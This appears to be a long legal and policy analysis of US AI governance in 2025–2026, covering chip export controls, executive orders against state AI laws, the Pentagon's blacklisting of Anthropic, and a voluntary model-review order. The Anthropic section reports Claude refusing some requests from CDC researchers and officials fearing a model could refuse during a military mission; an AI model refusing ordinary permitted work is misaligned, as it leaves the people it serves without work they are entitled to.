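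In December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely.

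The government's share changed from a payment for a licence to a customs duty. The new review policy covered only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumed denial for chips going to China directly from another country. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring it to the United States first to qualify. The day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on advanced chips imported for customers outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

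The duty on chips that enter the country only to leave again looks designed to get around the ban on licence fees, and it is probably easier to defend in court than the 15% deal. Trump imposed it under a trade law other than IEEPA, so the Supreme Court's tariff ruling did not decide whether it is legal. A challenger could argue that it is really a tax on exports. That argument seems reasonable, but once again the companies best placed to make it had little reason to sue, because they wanted the sales.

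### What the controls achieved

The case for the controls is that frontier AI needs many advanced chips, American companies design the best ones, and China would use some of them for its military. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Huawei's chips were still behind Nvidia's in absolute performance when Trump changed course on the H200. Exporters then sought permission to sell more than 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 by 11 May 2026, according to *US-Exportgenehmigungen* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. If those figures are right, Chinese companies still badly wanted older-generation American chips, which is some evidence that the controls had kept computing power scarce.

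Critics of the controls argue that scarcity gave China a reason to build its own chip industry. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia lost its entire Chinese market share and that Chinese firms stepped up work on substitutes. U.S. officials came to think that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips might slow that effort. The chip industry also had a broader complaint about competitiveness. In comments on another January 2025 chip rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that other governments were negotiating trade deals to open markets for their companies while the United States had negotiated none.

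The frequent changes also made US export policy harder for Chinese buyers to rely on. A government can reopen a market in two days, but its former customers may not return as quickly. Between April 2025 and January 2026, a Chinese company planning a data centre saw Washington block the H20, promise licences for it, and then offer the much better H200 on new terms. By then Beijing had its own reasons for caution, and it initially blocked H200 imports. In July 2026, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a congressional committee that very few of the approved chips had been delivered.

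### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. The rule released on 15 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other restricted countries, or whose parent companies are based there. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Because BIS suspects buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are passing chips on, the rule also requires licences for chips going to those countries, unless the recipient is American-owned. With these additions, exporters need licences for about 45 countries whoever the buyer is, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

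The same rule finally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The administration rejected Biden's worldwide licensing system but has built a narrower one that is stricter in places. For example, the new rule's remote-access threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export without a licence as a small order, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

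BIS's press release announcing the rule (BIS, 2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. The rule also had immediate effects on companies outside China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warned that chip designers based in Israel, for instance, cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule and face disruption unless they already have BIS's approval.

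BIS's power to impose all of this is doubtful. The agency had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also urged Congress to pass a bill giving it authority over remote access, which Congress has not done. BIS now argues that a data centre makes a new "transfer" of its chips when it starts using them for a restricted customer. That is plausible when an exporter sells chips knowing what they are for. It is less plausible when an operator already served Chinese customers and has changed nothing. WilmerHale noted that the rule does not identify which prohibition such an operator would be breaking. An operator could sue on the ground that BIS exceeded its statutory authority, one of the few arguments the 2018 exemption leaves open.

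Comments close on 19 January 2027. Operators that already provide restricted customers with this much computing power need a licence by about 17 February, so an operator that waits for the comment period to end will have 29 days to get one, while Congress's target for deciding a licence application is 30 days.

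## Executive orders used to deregulate AI and to block state laws

A president can use executive orders to remove rules on AI as quickly as to impose them. On 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed agencies to undo what they had done under Biden's order. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, aimed at state laws. The January order was mostly within his power because federal agencies work for the president, but he has no such authority over state legislatures.

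*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) required three White House advisers to immediately review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder "America's global AI dominance". Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

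These changes had to be "consistent with applicable law", so changing a final rule normally required another rulemaking. Trump therefore told officials who could not finish immediately to provide "all available exemptions" in the meantime. BIS used a similar stopgap that May, when it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule long before repealing it. Officials had less to undo for AI developers because the quarterly reporting rule was still a proposal.

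### The December 2025 order

Trump targeted state AI laws by executive order after Congress declined to block them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans were trying again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it he complained of "50 different regulatory regimes", state laws that force "ideological bias" into models, and states regulating beyond their borders. He also gave federal officials six main tasks.

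| Section | Task | Deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The attorney general creates a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January | Created on 9 January |
| 4 | The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March | Missed; no list by 24 April |
| 5 | The Commerce Department makes states with listed laws ineligible for part of their broadband grants | 11 March | Missed; no notice by 29 September |
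| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list in April |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains when its statute preempts state AI laws | 11 March | Proposed on 1 July; not final by late November |
| 8 | White House advisers recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Published on 20 March |

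The Commerce Department's list has no legal force of its own, but the broadband condition and the FCC proceeding both depend on it. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) described the agencies' assignments as difficult, with a tight timetable and a need for policies that could survive in court. The attorney general only had to assign some lawyers, and she did so a day before her deadline.

Section 5 also required every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had an offending law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.

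The order's exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI limit only the recommendation to Congress. The task force can still sue over a child-safety law, and the Commerce Department can still list one. The exceptions are therefore narrower than many readers assumed. The law firm ZwillGen, for example, told clients in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) that the order explicitly carved child-safety protections out of the preemption effort.

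### Why an order cannot override a state law

The Constitution makes itself, federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law. An agency's regulation can also override a state law if Congress gave the agency power to issue it, but a president's statement of policy cannot. Preemption requires a federal law, whether Congress preempts state law expressly or courts infer preemption because a state law conflicts with a federal one or because federal regulation leaves no room for it.

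Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) compared the order with airline deregulation. Congress passed a statute that freed airlines from federal control and barred states from regulating their prices, routes and services. Trump wants a similar result for AI without a statute. Deregulation makes his task harder, because every federal rule he removes leaves less federal law for state laws to conflict with.

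The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws may also count against the president. The senators rejected only one particular moratorium, and a failed bill does not prohibit anything. But when the Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills, justices gave weight to Congress's decision in 1947 to reject a seizure power.

The Justice Department can sue a state whose law it thinks is unconstitutional or preempted, as it did over Arizona's immigration law in 2010, but it can't win by showing that the law is bad for American AI companies. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, overstated the limits on the president's power when he said in MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI* that the president had no "free-standing authority" even to challenge state AI laws without Congress.

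### Suing the states

Attorney General Pam Bondi's memo creating the task force repeated the order's grounds for challenging state AI laws, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The task force's lawyers could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

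The commerce argument rests on a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's power over trade between states. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and it may not burden interstate commerce far more than its local benefits justify. A law is not invalid merely because it affects companies in other states, as nearly every AI law does. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farmers were in other states. A state AI law that treats local and outside developers alike should usually survive too.

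The first big test was Colorado's 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination", which Trump had singled out in the order. The law, due to take effect on 30 June 2026, required developers of AI systems used in areas such as hiring, education and health care to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, arguing that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its Grok model expresses, and that the law reached any system affecting even one Colorado resident.

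The Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later with a different argument, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The Colorado law exempted uses of AI meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department said that the state was therefore compelling and authorising discrimination by race and sex, in violation of the Equal Protection Clause. This claim was probably stronger than one based on interstate commerce, but it would not work against a law on safety testing or incident reports, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

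No court ruled on either argument. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature, but Colorado politicians had been arguing about the original law for years and its start date was approaching anyway. The administration got much of what it wanted, but no precedent it could use elsewhere.

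In August the department again backed xAI, in the company's suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). This time it filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's view. The exceptions in section 8 would not help Minnesota if it argued that its ban protects children, because they cover only the proposal to Congress.

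### Withholding broadband money

The grant condition concerns the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion. States are spending about half of that on building networks. Trump's order targets the other half, the "non-deployment" money, which states had hoped to use for purposes such as teaching people to use the internet.

The Supreme Court requires Congress to state clearly any conditions it attaches to money for states, so that a state knows what it is accepting. The conditions must also relate to the purpose of the spending and must not be coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol, since young drivers were crossing state lines to drink. Later decisions added that Congress may not surprise states with new conditions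 after they have joined a programme.

These limits apply to Congress, but a president has no spending power of his own, so he must also show that Congress let him impose the condition. The best candidate is a clause that lets the Commerce Department approve any other use of the money "determined necessary" to meet the programme's goals. That seems a poor fit, because a power to decide what states may buy does not obviously extend to their AI laws. Trump's order told the department to explain how a patchwork of state AI laws threatens broadband projects, presumably to link the two, but a law on testing chatbots does not make it harder to lay cable.

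Republicans in Congress had tried to write an AI condition into the BEAD statute in 2025. Senator Cantwell, who opposed their bill, warned in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, that it would let the department take back money already committed to states and reissue it with the moratorium attached. The bill's sponsor denied that it would go that far. Still, the attempt to add a condition by amendment makes it look less likely that the statute already allowed one. In March 2026, senior House Democrats called the plan in Trump's order "blatantly unlawful and a clear impoundment of appropriated funds", according to Roth (2026) in Broadband Breakfast.

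A coercion argument would be weaker, because the $900 million Missouri stood to lose was a large sum for broadband but a small part of the state's annual spending.

No state had formally lost money over an AI law by 29 September 2026, because the Commerce Department had not issued the notice. It had not issued its general guidance on the money either, so up to $21 billion was on hold, including money for states with no AI laws. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) listed the dates officials had missed, starting in March. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April he expected a plan within two months, and the head of the department's broadband agency told a House subcommittee in June that guidance would come "this summer".

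The delay may have made the threat more effective, because states can't easily challenge a condition in court before it is published. Legislators also had to guess which laws the department would consider onerous. One official said that it was looking at "a handful" of states. Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance 'Over the Next Two Months'* (2026) reports that at the April hearing, Senator Brian Schatz asked whether the standard was basically "Don't legislate". Lutnick answered that everyone should work together on best practices.

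The department's grant terms of November 2025 also bar states that take the money from enforcing certain laws on broadband prices and net neutrality against companies that the programme funds. In October 2026 consumer groups urged California to refuse $1.42 billion unless the department dropped this condition (Keith, 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*). The department could add a similar condition on state AI laws, and a state that signed would have to argue afterwards that it had not really agreed.

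### Statements by the trade and communications regulators

The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On 1 July 2026, almost four months after Trump's deadline, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. The FTC's theory is that people expect accurate answers from an AI system, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers towards an ideological goal. The FTC (2026) argued that a state law that makes a company do this is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

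As the law firm Steptoe pointed out in *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a policy statement is guidance. It explains how an agency reads the law but doesn't change it, so the FTC would have to persuade a judge that section 5 itself preempts the state law. But section 5 has coexisted for decades with state consumer-protection laws, many of them stricter. The supposed conflict also depends on companies not telling users how they adjust their models to avoid discrimination. A company that disclosed this could probably obey both the state and the FTC.

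The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, objected that the plan would also violate the First Amendment by making the FTC judge which AI outputs are accurate. The objection is awkward for the administration because xAI had used the same amendment against Colorado.

The main example in the FTC's proposed policy statement was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had replaced seven weeks earlier. *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) notes the revision. If the commission finalises the statement, it will need to target a different law.

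The statement could still affect companies. The FTC could sue a company for doing what a state required, and few would want to be the test case. Some might change their products or leave the state, even if they thought the FTC was wrong.

The FCC has an even harder task because Congress gave it power over communications by wire and radio, and no statute tells it to regulate AI models. A national reporting standard for AI developers would therefore be vulnerable to challenge under the major questions doctrine. Trump told the FCC only to start a proceeding on whether to adopt one, and the proceeding had to wait for the Commerce Department's list.

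### What the states did

*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states passed 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, down from 121 in the same period of 2025. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29, although ten of the states that had passed none were still in session.

Missouri senators hesitated over a bill to ensure that a person or company was always liable for harm caused by AI, because colleagues feared losing the $900 million. Louisiana legislators pulled or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office said the White House opposed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Both states are solidly Republican, so a request from Trump's White House may have mattered as much as the money.

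Nationally, the amount of broadband funding does little to explain which states passed AI laws. States that had passed one by July had an average of $742 million in funding, compared with $921 million for those that had not. This gap could suggest that the threat deterred states, but it depends on how California is counted. Brennen expected California to legislate later in the year, and if it is moved into the first group, the states with new laws have the higher average.

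The subjects of the laws also changed. Legislators in both parties passed many laws on chatbots and data centres, which overlap with the order's exceptions, while broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared. Brennen thought the order may have influenced this shift, but that chatbots and data centres would have attracted attention without it.

The order did not stop states from regulating frontier models. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers to adopt safety frameworks and report serious incidents. By early July 2026, Illinois legislators had passed a similar bill that added yearly audits by outside firms. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked for a veto.

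### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of preemption say that a model sold nationwide cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025. Its head, Matt Schruers, cited online safety laws, some of which make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. In the debate reported by Keith, he also argued that small companies would suffer most and that some services might leave states with difficult rules. CCIA estimated that preemption would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but most of that is tax revenue that depends on the group's assumption of faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that no independent estimate supports the figure.

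Opponents reply that Trump wants to remove the only binding rules on many AI risks before anything replaces them. The "minimally burdensome national standard" in his order does not exist, and the federal review of frontier models that he set up in June 2026 is voluntary. The opponents seem to have the better argument on frontier safety, where a patchwork of state laws has hardly appeared, since Illinois built on the California and New York model. Schruers has a stronger case on chatbots and consumer protection, where many states are legislating at once and differ on issues such as age checks.

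Many state officials accept that Congress should set some national rules. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged it to regulate AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). In November, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government handle national and international risks and let states govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee, according to *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* (PYMNTS).

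The White House sent Congress its own recommendation in March, a four-page list of priorities. The bill that has got furthest toward those priorities came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft limited preemption of state laws to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and apply their general laws to AI companies.

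After the Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed on 19 November to turn the bill into "floor preemption". Federal law would set a national minimum and override weaker state rules, but companies would still have to follow more protective state laws.

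## The Pentagon's threats and blacklisting of Anthropic in 2026

The government is also a customer of AI companies, and in 2026 it used that position against Anthropic. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted the company to drop two limits on how the military could use its model Claude. When Anthropic refused, officials threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act (DPA), then blacklisted it under two purchasing statutes. A court in California struck down the blacklisting under one statute, and a court in Washington upheld it under the other.

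### The ultimatum

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person making the decision. These terms caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

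That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. In January he ordered similar language added to all of the department's AI contracts.

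On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If he did not, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the DPA to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that the military needed it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

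### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Biden had used the Defense Production Act (DPA) only to ask AI developers questions. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the president prioritize orders, allocate goods and services, and make companies accept contracts. Presidents have rarely used the powers beyond priority orders, so courts have said little about their limits. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the Act's reach depends on exactly what the government demands. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but his analysis gives the government's arguments considerable weight.

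The easiest demand to defend would have been faster delivery of the service Anthropic already sold. Title I plainly allows this, and agencies routinely use it to buy software. The usual objections would be weak because Anthropic would not have to make a new product or express anything new, and Congress clearly granted the power. But priority delivery would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company can normally reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic's terms included the two limits.

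Hegseth more likely wanted the same model on different terms. The government could argue that removing a clause from a contract does not change the product, and that the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses covers contract terms. The Commerce Department can also override the rule about regular terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it offers no one Claude without them. The government's argument is probably stronger. Anthropic's own evidence in the later lawsuit was that its limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual and that it had no technical means of enforcing them. This makes it harder to say that removing them creates a new product. A compelled-speech objection also seems fairly weak, because the clause governs what the customer does with Claude.

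The government would have had the most difficulty forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks. Its best textual argument would have been that the DPA defines "services" to include developing critical technology. Some agencies also think they can require companies to accept contracts for products the companies don't ordinarily make. But the statute doesn't clearly give them that power, and the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A retrained model looks much more like a new product than an existing model under a new contract does.

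Rozenshtein compared this demand with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not given the government that power. The government would have a stronger case under the DPA, which does grant powers to compel companies, but judges might still hesitate to make a company build something that conflicts with its own product.

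Ordering Anthropic to retrain its model also raises a serious First Amendment question. If a developer's choices about how its model answers are editorial choices, the order would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has protected some decisions by social media companies about what to show their users, but it has not settled whether training a model gets similar protection. The major questions doctrine would also help Anthropic, because the DPA does not clearly authorize the government to order retraining.

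Defying a DPA order is a crime, so Anthropic would probably have obeyed one under protest and, within days, asked a court to block it. Hegseth never issued an order, and Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of the week. No court therefore ruled on any of the three demands, and a later defence secretary could make the same threat for as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

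### Two posts and two designations

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

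The same day, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, four days after announcing the result.

He used two statutes, both of which let officials exclude risky suppliers of information technology.

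| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | Executive agencies |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage the technology, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
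| Main safeguards | Consultation, a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notice to Congress | A similar finding and notice to the supplier first, with a shorter procedure for urgent national security needs |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |

The designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. Section 3252 covers purchases for sensitive national security systems and does not let the secretary forbid a contractor's unrelated business. Under section 4713, the Pentagon barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but not in work for other customers.

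Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, supplied the justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

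Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand. According to its D.C. Circuit brief (Anthropic, 2026), it received notice on 4 March but did not receive the section 4713 determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had gone to court.

### The California case

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against Trump's instruction, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The injunction restored the situation of 27 February while the case continued. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed but didn't ask for an emergency stay.

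On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her most important finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech. To prove retaliation, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

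Much of Lin's evidence came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo counted the company's dealings with the press as part of the risk. The government said it had acted because Anthropic refused the contract terms. Lin did not accept this, because nobody had called the same limits a security risk in the two years they had been in place, or raised a designation until the dispute became public.

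She also found that the government had violated due process by denying Anthropic a hearing beforehand without showing that urgency justified it. She read section 3252 to mean that a supplier openly insisting on contract terms is not an "adversary" trying to subvert a system. The government's factual case had also weakened, because it had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could get into Claude after delivery and had conceded that the model was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

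Lin's retaliation finding is most persuasive for the broadest measures. A disagreement over military contracts does not explain why a Pentagon supplier should stop using Claude for its own accounting, or why the personnel office needed to block it. The finding is less persuasive for the Pentagon's refusal to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, because buyers ordinarily make such choices and Hegseth's ultimatum demanded different terms, not silence.

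### The D.C. Circuit and deference to the military

The case over section 4713 went differently. On 11 March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation while the court considered the case. Three judges refused on 8 April in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They compared the harm to each side and concluded that a financial loss to one company mattered less than making the military keep an unwanted supplier of important technology during an active conflict. They also said that Anthropic had not shown that the designation was deterring it from speaking while the case went on. They did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but they thought Anthropic's case was substantial enough to hear quickly.

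At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the Pentagon's distrust of the supplier could be reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision. The court then asked for more written arguments and received the last of them in August.

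On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that section 4713 requires no bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He distinguished Lin's ruling because it involved section 3252, which refers to an "adversary", while section 4713 refers to "any person". Henderson, dissenting, thought section 4713 also required malicious intent.

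The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) described the two incidents that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused some requests from government researchers, and the Pentagon said Anthropic had objected to a military operation. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission.

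Lin had considered the same incidents and thought they showed little. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In a conversation with another supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company did not object.

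The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. The D.C. Circuit majority found that Hegseth's section 4713 order responded to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term and was unconnected to its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. It also treated the Pentagon's failure to give the required notice as harmless error, a mistake that did not affect the outcome. The ruling makes retaliation harder to prove when a company both criticises the government and refuses its terms. But because the majority rejected the retaliation claim on the facts, the ruling does not appear to let officials punish critics whenever they cite national security.

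Judicial deference makes most sense when the military is deciding what to buy. Judges are poorly placed to decide whether a commander can rely on a model in combat, and mistakes could be fatal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created by a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. But the Pentagon could have avoided that uncertainty by ending the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers.

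The argument is much weaker as a reason for skipping notice. Hegseth claimed an urgent need to act, but the Pentagon gave itself about six months to stop using Claude.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" could also apply well beyond Anthropic. Most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests, so an agency could in principle exclude almost any of them for refusals it dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The objection has some force, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. But Congress wrote "any person" in section 4713, although it had already used "adversary" in section 3252.

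### How long review took, and what it cost

Lin issued her first order 27 days after the posts and her final judgment six months after them. The D.C. Circuit took almost seven months from the posts to rule on the other designation, even on an expedited schedule. Its ruling came five days before the Pentagon's 30 September deadline for ending all its Anthropic-related activities. Even if Anthropic had won, the ruling would have come after most of the work of removing Claude was due.

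Before Lin's injunction, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. The injunction prevented part of the damage. The D.C. Circuit judges pointed to evidence that the publicity had won Anthropic new users, but they accepted that the company could not recover its losses from the government even if it won.

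Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the section 3252 designation, but the Pentagon can use section 4713 to order contractors to stop using Anthropic's products in work they do for it. Some contractors have had to certify that they don't use them.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. By 20 November, more than eight months after Hegseth signed the designation, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

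## The 2026 order for voluntary model review and the White House accord

While the Pentagon fought Anthropic in court, the White House asked AI developers to cooperate. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invited developers to let the government test their most capable models before release. On 29 September he signed an accord with six technology executives, who promised that their companies would audit their own safety controls. Neither document legally requires companies to do anything.

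### The June order

The order, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), cites no particular statute as its authority. It hardly needed one, because it instructs only federal agencies. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) until 1 August to set up the review.

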